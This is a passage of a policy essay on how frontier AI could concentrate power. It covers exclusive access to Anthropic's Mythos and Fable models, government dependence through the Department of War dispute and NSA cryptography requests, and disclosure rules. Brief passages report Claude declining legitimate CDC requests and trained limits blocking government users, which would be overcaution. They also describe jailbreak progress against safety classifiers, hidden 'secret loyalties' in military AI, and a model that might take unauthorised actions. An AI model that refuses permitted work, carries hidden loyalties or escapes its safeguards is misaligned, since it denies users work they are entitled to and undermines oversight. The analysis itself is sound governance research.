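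On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore could not check how independent they were.

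A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone. The length of the exclusivity period depends on which of these steps counts as ending it.

| What ended the period | Date | Days from February 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's launch partners had access | April 7 at the latest | 42 at most |
| The public could use a comparable model for most purposes | June 9 | 105 |
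| The public could use a Claude model with comparable hacking ability | Had not happened by December 5 | 284 so far |

Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7, so the true figure in the first row is probably three or four weeks. Under the illustrative 60-day threshold, Anthropic would not have met the trigger if Glasswing's members counted as independent parties, but would have met it on April 25 if they did not.

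The last row covers only Anthropic's products, and a rival's release could have ended the period sooner. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If that forecast was right and no one was quicker, the period for hacking ability would be between 9 and 15 months.

### Head start or gatekeeper

Anthropic argued that Glasswing's restricted access would help defenders. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, so releasing the model to everyone at once would have favoured attackers. Giving it first to a closed group of people who maintain widely used software would let them fix that software before similar models spread. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck.

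The opposing argument is that a private company decided which software mattered enough to protect and whom to trust with the model, using criteria that no legislature had set and giving those it turned away no appeal. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had only 200 members. A small hospital supplier outside the group had to wait while large technology companies and a bank inside it secured their systems.

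For some weeks, Anthropic's staff could also find security holes in every major operating system, and hardly anyone else could. This is a real example of the situation of the director and the defence ministry. Critics can find it troubling without believing that Anthropic misused the model, since the next company in the same position may have a different chief executive.

The two arguments are compatible. The flaws are evidence that limited access did some good, and a general release in April might have done serious harm. Neither point is a reason for the developer to pick the members. Anthropic partly accepted this, suggesting that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might be ideal for such work in the medium term. In October, however, existing members moved into one tier of Anthropic's own Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply to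 the company for access.

### The same model as two products

Since June, Anthropic has sold its strongest model in two forms. Fable is for everyone, and Mythos is the same underlying model with safeguards removed in some areas, for organisations that Anthropic approves. The company kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September, releasing Fable generally and limiting Mythos to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

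Version 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. By then the price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% below Mythos Preview. This lowers a barrier to use that a count of who has access would not measure.

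Separate AI systems called classifiers enforce the division. When Fable 5 launched, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that a classifier detected as being about cybersecurity or most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in tests the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks.

The model was therefore not exclusive for writing software or analysing a contract, but it still was for breaking into computers. A regulator who asked only whether the public could use Anthropic's best model would have answered yes and missed the exclusive hacking capability, which is the part that matters for a seizure of power. So each of the four measures has to apply to one capability at a time.

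Another classifier looked for distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's outputs. Anthropic said it worried that copied abilities could spread without safeguards. The classifier also protects the company's lead by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

The barrier between the two products is software, and people try to get around it. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks all the blocked abilities), but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. If such a method spread, the hacking ability would no longer be exclusive, even if no one had decided to widen access.

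On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, because of concern about a jailbreak. Anthropic complied by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the grounds for the order, arguing that the technique the government had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that some US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, under a separate approval. General access returned from July 1, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

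For 19 days, the public had neither model, while Anthropic's American staff could still use both under the order. Glasswing's members presumably kept the older Mythos Preview, since the order did not affect other models. The government's precaution had made access more exclusive, much as Anthropic's precautions had in April.

### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Withholding a dangerous model protects the public but also prolongs the holder's exclusive access to it. This conflict is central to any trigger based on access. Anthropic's announcement of November 30 is a good test of such a trigger if it is clear what the company delayed, but press reports differ on this. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan,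 2026) refers to a delay to the release in its headline but to the training in its text.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In separate decisions with no fixed length, Anthropic also paused general releases and limited how its own staff could use one frontier model.

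| What Anthropic delayed | Who could use the model meanwhile | Effect on exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model, by at least six weeks | Nobody, because it did not exist yet | None at first; the period starts later |
| General release of new frontier models, until the classifiers that block misuse improve | Anthropic, and anyone it chose to admit | The period gets longer |
| Full internal use of one frontier model, during further testing | A limited part of Anthropic | Fewer insiders have access |

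The six-week delay, which drew most of the attention, is therefore the one that does not make access more exclusive. It may even reduce Anthropic's lead if rivals keep training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was a sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computing time for later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would come forward if the public statement were false. Nolan reports a sacrifice that is harder to fake: Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

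The pause in releases makes access more exclusive for as long as the classifiers fall short. The limit on internal use is harder to judge, because it protects most of the company's systems from a model that might take unauthorised actions but also leaves fewer people with access to that model.

Some periods of exclusive access may never end. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of the two companies fear some unreleased models are too powerful ever to release. If they are right, a trigger that forced a release after 60 days would be unsafe. But a rule that suspended this deadline whenever a company declared its model dangerous would exempt the models that a plotter would most want.

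One possible solution, again as an illustration, would be to count time toward the trigger only while the holder itself is using the model. A company that barred both the public and its own staff from using a dangerous model would owe nothing, because nobody would have the capability. A company that withheld the model from others but used it for its own research, products or strategy would have to account for that use. Safety testing would need an exception, but a limited one, since almost any use of a model teaches its developer something about its safety.

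### Exclusivity by contract: OpenAI and Microsoft

Mythos Preview was exclusive because Anthropic controlled the accounts. Companies can also create exclusivity by contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. The licence limited who could work with the model's internals, but other customers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service.

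The agreement made an exception for AGI. According to OpenAI's website, its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The clause kept a commercial partner from owning rights to the technology OpenAI considered most important. It would also have left OpenAI as the only organisation with rights to its best model when exclusive control mattered most.

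A great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would count as having reached AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. A company could pass or fail that test for reasons unrelated to how much its models could threaten a government.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Products that let other developers build on OpenAI's models would stay exclusive to Microsoft's cloud until AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone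 or with other partners.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would now have much less effect on their agreement.

Contracts give a regulator a written record of exclusive rights. A trigger could, for example, require developers to report any agreement that gives one partner sole rights to a frontier model, or that changes those rights when the model reaches a stated capability. The regulator would then have to distinguish agreements that make a partner the only seller from those that make it the only user. Microsoft's cloud exclusivity determined where customers bought access and could raise the price, but anyone willing to pay could still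 use the models.

### Sharing capabilities and enlarging the club

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has powerful AI to itself. They also recommend that developers share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and build security that holds even against senior executives. They concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while seizing power, but argue that no single person can remove some of them, such as government oversight or technically enforced terms of service.

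Sharing through accounts does not belong in that group. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on its own service and those of three cloud companies, and it decided who could sign in. Such access can end quickly. In the June suspension, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and Anthropic had to disable both models immediately. A chief executive planning to seize power could close the accounts of every organisation likely to resist. Giving those organisations the weights would prevent this, but would also give thieves more places to steal them from. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is closer to durable sharing because it gives Microsoft a right to the models until 2032, but Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI and so hardly a neutral check.

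Since June, Anthropic has kept 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models to detect misuse, and it logs each time its staff read that data. Members cannot monitor Anthropic's own use of the model in the same way. They could notice an attack on their own systems, but not one that Anthropic's staff were preparing against someone else.

Giving many organisations access does little to guard against abuse if they depend on the system's holder or on one another. Suppose each of 20 organisations has a 10% chance of noticing an abuse and objecting publicly. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 would stay silent for the same reason, such as fear of losing access, the chance stays near 10%. Several of Glasswing's launch partners have ties to Anthropic. Anthropic rents most of its computers from Amazon and Google, and Google is also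 a competitor, which gives it a reason to speak up that Amazon may not have.

The effect of sharing access also depends on the capability. When a defender uses a shared model to find and repair a flaw, nobody can exploit that flaw anymore, including the model's holder, even if the holder closes the defender's account the next day. Sharing hacking ability with defenders therefore permanently reduces the holder's own power to attack them. Glasswing, for example, reduced Anthropic's power to attack the software of Glasswing members.

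Few other capabilities work like this. An organisation can use a model that excels at political strategy or persuasion for its own ends, but doing so creates no lasting protection for the rest of society. If 200 companies get such a model, the original holder has 200 new competitors for influence, and everyone else faces 201 strong actors instead of one. That may still be better than one, because the actors can oppose each other, but it is worse if they share interests, for instance if all of them gain from weaker regulation. Sharing the ability to design weapons is more dangerous still, since every new recipient is another possible attacker and the people the weapons threaten are no safer.

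## One government as the dominant client

Unlike the other organisations that might share a frontier system, a government commands an army and can order a developer to cut off its other customers. Single-client dependence means that one government body is the only or dominant user of a frontier capability, or can bar others from it. The government may buy most of a developer's output, have the sole right to use a capability, or be able to stop others from getting one, and any of these can occur without the others.

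### A sign for each situation

A regulator could look for a different sign of each situation. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and no law uses them.

| Situation | Measurable sign | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A government buys most of the output | Its share of the developer's revenue | More than 50% |
| A government alone may use a capability | Contract clauses that give it sole or earlier use | Any sole use, or a head start of more than 60 days |
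| A government can stop others from getting a capability | Releases that developers withheld or delayed at its request | Any delay of more than 30 days |

Revenue share is the easiest of these signs to find in a company's accounts, but it is the weakest. Suppose one agency has sole use of a model that can break into most military networks. At $125 per million output tokens, Anthropic's original price for Mythos Preview, the agency could generate a billion tokens a day for about $46 million a year. That would be about 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. Another developer might earn 80% of its revenue from a ministry that sorts tax forms with a model anyone can buy. Only the second developer would cross the 50% threshold, although it gives its client no power that others lack.

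Contract clauses show exclusivity more directly. A clause granting early access can matter almost as much as one granting sole access, because an agency that gets each new model 90 days before anyone else could find and exploit software flaws before the software's owners had the tools to look for them. Governments can also get priority without a clause. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders first.

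Power over release is the hardest of the three to observe because a government can use it without buying anything. A phone call may be enough if the company expects trouble if it refuses.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That averages at most $100 million a year, about 0.25% of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing in the summer of 2026. The department was therefore never Anthropic's dominant client financially.

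The terms allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

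In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for the refusal. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would not rule them out. The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may conduct. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal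 Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the immediate disagreement was about who would decide how the military could use Claude.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and that none would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security because they might sabotage or tamper with government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

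Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, and that the department was still requiring it to supply Claude for up to six months. The government could threaten far more of Anthropic's business than its own purchases, which is another reason its share of Anthropic's revenue is a poor guide to its influence.

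Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. The courts reached opposite results.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings, and she thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her order permanently blocks the challenged measures but leaves the department free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular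 AI, 2026).

On September 25, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted the department's view that it could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. Limits that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation under way overseas. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

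The two courts also gave different weight to past refusals. Lin described a 2025 incident in which Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal like this is weak evidence that a company would sabotage a client, but it does support the narrower worry that a model's training may limit what a client can do in ways the client cannot foresee.

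On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. The full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably take up this one too. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lawyers have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

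### The National Security Agency and code-breaking research

Another part of the US government, the National Security Agency (NSA), has influenced what developers study. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In private talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

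In early December the New York Times reported, in an account summarised by Digg, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The two companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that did not announce a pause. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also agreed that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

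Two days later, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited unnamed sources who said all three companies had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's had nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Both accounts could be true if the companies paused and chose not to mention it, but the public record does not establish that they did.

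Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The last comparable US effort, in the 1990s, tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and failed.

A first-look rule would give the NSA earlier access to a discovery without any purchase. The agency could use that time to warn people who rely on a weak code, or to read their messages. In this case, on December 2, it publicly warned them and urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes that do not share the weakness. That was sooner than even the companies had anticipated. As users switch, the discovery becomes less valuable, though a spy agency could still use it to decrypt old traffic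 it has stored.

### Has the government been blocking releases?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims more broadly, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim appears in the summary of a proposal for federal legislation, with no example or source. ARI also has a reason to portray the current arrangement as arbitrary, since it wants Congress to replace it.

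VandeHei's reporting supports part of the claim. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA "occasionally" slows unreleased ones. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and does not know why officials keep it hidden. That matches ARI's description of unspecified criteria, but "several" and "occasionally" suggest less frequent intervention than "regularly" does. VandeHei does not name the models or his sources, so his account and ARI's may come from the same conversations.

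The publicly known case is the June 12 order, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers for 19 days. It shows that the government can cut off access quickly, but it applied to models already on sale. Officials have probably stopped some releases too, but the evidence doesn't show how many, for how long, or under what legal authority.

These details matter for a control-based trigger because the developer's staff and the agency that tested a blocked model may still be able to use it. A block made for safety can therefore give a government exclusive access without any contract. A useful disclosure rule could, for example, require developers to record each government request to delay a model, the reason for it, and any use the government made of the model during the delay.

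ARI proposes emergency orders that could halt a model's development or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The proposal would not prevent the government from using the model while an order was in force, so it protects against arbitrary blocking better than against exclusive access.

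### The case for giving a government first or sole access

Governments have good arguments for special access to some capabilities. A model that can break into power stations or read bank traffic resembles a weapon, and most people accept that private companies should not decide alone who gets one. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of this argument in December, saying the government was right to decide who sees code-breaking research and when. The NSA has specialists few other agencies can match. Confidential warnings also let defenders prepare before attackers learn of a weakness.

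Military commanders can also argue that soldiers may lose a tool in the middle of an operation if its supplier can object to the mission. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position. He objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses because that leaves commanders uncertain.

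The security argument supports a head start more than permanent sole access. Government secrets also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool widely attributed to the NSA, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers around the world. The agency had kept the underlying Windows flaw to itself for years. Microsoft released a patch only weeks before the leak, and many users had not installed it.

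The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a newly found security flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh the factors set out in a charter that the White House published in 2017. A similar process for discoveries made by AI would let a government see them first, while giving agencies with defensive duties a vote on how long they stay secret. The executive branch would still make the whole decision.

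A democratic mandate has limits too. Voters choose officials to act under public laws, and they cannot judge criteria that officials keep secret. The mandate also belongs to the state as a whole. If one agency or one president has sole use of a decisive capability, the other branches may be unable to check its use. The word "lawful" in the department's contract term offers less protection when the law lags behind the technology or the user is trying to escape the law.

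A private company that refuses a government also exercises power without public accountability. No voter chose Amodei or approved Anthropic's two prohibitions, and another executive might refuse a government for commercial or partisan reasons. If Anthropic had the only model capable of defending a country's networks, its refusal could put the country at risk. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the power to decline to help with an operation is smaller than the power to run one. Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

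A company's refusal has less power when the government can turn to a comparable supplier. Anthropic's refusal delayed and inconvenienced the department but could not stop it from acting, because Hegseth could point to other vendors. Having more suppliers would weaken any one company's hold over the government, but also the protection the public gets when a company refuses an abusive request. That protection would survive only if several suppliers insisted on the same limit or the law imposed it.

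### Several suppliers for military AI

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. Their main worry is a secret loyalty hidden in military systems. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having hidden one. With a single supplier, there is a 5% chance that every system has the secret loyalty. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least one has hidden a loyalty rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³), but each supplier provides only a third of the systems. The chance that all three have hidden one is 1 in 8,000.

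Control of a third of an army may still be enough for a coup, so the other suppliers' systems must be able to resist one. The largest supplier's share matters more than the number of suppliers, and three suppliers with 80, 15 and 5% of the systems give little more protection than one. The protection also depends on the suppliers being independent, because if all three adapted the same underlying model, a hidden loyalty in that model could be present in all their systems.

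Defence ministries have long had reasons to keep a second supplier. US procurement law allows, but does not require, the head of a defence agency to exclude a company from a competition to establish or maintain an alternative supplier, for example so that one is available in a national emergency.

In 1984 the US Air Force began splitting its orders for F-16 fighter engines between Pratt & Whitney, until then the only supplier, and General Electric. It was unhappy with the reliability of the existing engine and wanted a supplier that could lose business. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for the F-35 fighter because of its cost. Both decisions were about price, performance and supply. They show that a military can buy a complex product from two suppliers, but may give up the second one when budgets are tight.

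In June and July 2025 the department also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. But if every contract contains the same "any lawful use" term, one official could still direct all the systems for the same purpose.

Davidson and his co-authors therefore also want limits on how much military AI any one person can direct. As an illustration, a rule could require anyone who wants to direct more than 5% of a country's autonomous weapons to get approval from an official outside their chain of command. The rule would have to apply to the head of state too, who could otherwise dismiss anyone who refused. It could slow a response to a surprise attack, so it might exempt defence against incoming missiles, where a delay of minutes could be fatal.

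### One national project

A government could also bring frontier development into a single project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Supporters expect one site to be easier to guard against foreign spies than several companies. A single American project could also slow down for safety work without falling behind domestic rivals, and elected officials would oversee it.

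These benefits are uncertain. A single site has fewer entry points to guard but is a more valuable target, and China might respond by accelerating its own programme. The risk of concentrating power is clearer. The government would be the only client and user and would also decide on release, so all three forms of dependence would arise at once. Engineers who objected would have no rival frontier developer to join. Davidson and his co-authors' warning about a sole project also applies here, even if the first people in charge are trustworthy, because their successors would inherit the same control.

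They urge governments to be careful about centralising development. A government that centralises anyway could restore some of the lost checks by having two or more teams in the project build separate models, and by giving the legislature and the courts their own access to what those teams produce. It could also centralise only the work that needs secrecy.

The NSA's reported request is a narrow version of that last option, since it would put one field of research under one agency and leave the companies' other work alone. VandeHei reports that President Trump has also chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". Both steps give the intelligence agencies a larger role in frontier AI before Congress has decided how large that role should be, though neither amounts to a national project.

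## Who could observe each measure

For each of the five measures, somebody already knows the facts. A developer knows who has accounts on its best model, a chip maker knows who bought its chips, and officials know what their own contracts contain. A regulator would have to get these facts from people who may not want to share them, and get them before they change.

Market share, lead and compute share compare a company with its rivals, so an observer needs figures from several companies. Exclusive access and single-client dependence mostly result from what one holder does, and one well-placed employee could reveal either. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on how existing channels have worked.

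| Measure | What an observer must know | Who knows it now | Who could compel disclosure | Likely delay | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Sales or users of every rival | Each developer, for its own figures | US and EU competition authorities | Months to a year | Count users, or draw the market, to suit the company |
| Compute share | Chips that each company owns, rents and runs | Chip makers and cloud companies | The FTC, by special order | Months | Buy or rent through affiliates or abroad |
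| Lead | The best unreleased models of at least two companies | A few researchers at each company | The FTC, by special order; the European Commission, in part | Often longer than the lead itself | Test late, or test a weaker version |
| Exclusive access | Everyone who can use a capability, inside and outside the holder | The holder | The FTC, by special order; the European Commission and California, in part | Three months or more | Hand out token accounts, or keep some use out of the logs |
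| Single-client dependence | Contract terms and requests to delay releases | The agency and a few people at the company | Inspectors general and committees of Congress | Years, or never | Classify the contract, or make requests by phone |

### Merger filings and compulsory studies

Competition authorities can obtain information from companies that have broken no law. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of large mergers and acquisitions and then wait, normally 30 days, before completing them. This requirement covers purchases of voting shares and assets, but a buyer of non-voting shares generally need not file until it converts them into voting shares. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites press reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

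The filing rules also miss many other deals. In an earlier study, the FTC found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft completed 616 deals between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but fell outside the rules for other reasons. In 2024 large companies also began hiring start-ups' leading staff and licensing their technology without buying the companies, as Microsoft did with Inflection and Amazon with Adept.

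Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is more useful for a control-based trigger because it lets the agency demand written answers about a company's business and management even when it doesn't suspect an offence. In January 2024 the commissioners voted to send such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and staff published their findings in January 2025.

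Journalists had already reported the sums involved, but the orders revealed terms that the companies had not published. Cloud companies had received large stakes in the developers and rights to share their revenue, and some internal documents described buying the developer outright as a possibility. At least one agreement gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one barred the developer from releasing a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud, or from offering its own customers substantially better models than the partner could offer. This last restriction is directly relevant to exclusive access, although a developer bound by it could still keep a better model for its own staff.

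The law protects trade secrets, so the public version blacks out many details, and readers often cannot tell which partnership contains which clause. FTC staff saw the full documents and could have acted on them. The study was also slow, taking a year from orders to publication. In November 2024, after the companies had stopped supplying information, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic.

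The FTC could repeat its 2024 orders regularly, since Section 6(b) allows annual reports as well as special ones, and the agency has run its studies of the tobacco industry for decades. The five topics of the 2024 orders included market share and competition for inputs such as computing power, but not who could use unreleased models. Section 6(b) lets the FTC ask about a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management", which seems broad enough to cover that question.

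### Reports on computing power

The United States appears to have no general rule that makes companies report how many AI chips they own or rent. Executive Order 14110 would have led to one. It required companies to report large training runs, and anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 50,000 H100s, to report its location and size. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule. Export licences still give the department information about some chips that leave the country, but not about those that American companies install at home.

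Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, found no registration regime specifically for AI in the United States, although China registers algorithms and chatbots. Carmakers must register their cars and pesticide companies must register their pesticides, but AI developers only have to register as ordinary businesses.

Two EU rules provide some of this information. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must record how much computing power went into training it and give the figure to the Commission on request. That figure covers one training run and does not show how many chips the developer has. An energy-efficiency law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power capacity and energy use every year. An H100 chip with its share of the server draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts, so the rule covers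 sites with as few as 400 of them. But the reports do not identify who rents the machines, and defence sites are exempt.

Chip makers and cloud companies would be the best sources for a proper register, because their reports could be checked against each other. Suppose chip makers report selling 20 million H100-equivalents and buyers report owning 18 million. The missing 2 million might be in transit, broken, smuggled or hidden, but an inspector would know how many to look for. Cloud companies would also have to name their largest customers, since otherwise a developer that rents all its chips would not appear in the register. The developer could still avoid notice by spreading its rentals among affiliates or using a foreign provider that the regulator cannot reach.

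Cloud companies know more about AI developers than how many chips they use. FTC staff found that partnerships with developers gave cloud companies access to the developers' finances, customer usage and some technical information. Amazon or Microsoft might notice a partner's unusual project long before any official did. But a cloud company that owns part of a developer loses money if the developer gets into trouble, so a regulator could not count on it to volunteer what it sees.

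Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly have proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national office before deploying them. Developers would disclose the computing power and data used in training, the tests they had run, and what they knew of the model's capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, making unregistered models hard to sell.

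By comparing every leading developer's filings, officials could estimate how far ahead each one is much better than any outsider can now. The weakness is that the duty to register begins only at deployment, so a company that never deploys its best model would never have to register it. Hadfield leaves open how the rules should treat purely internal use.

### What the EU and California can demand

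The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to public security and to society as a whole, so officials could argue that one company's sole control of a hacking model qualifies.

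They would have more trouble showing that the Act applies. It covers models that a developer places on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before that point, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Under one of its recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, a company's own model is not on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product for others. A developer could rely on this for a model it keeps to itself. The Commission could reply that using the model to build the next public product is essential to that product.

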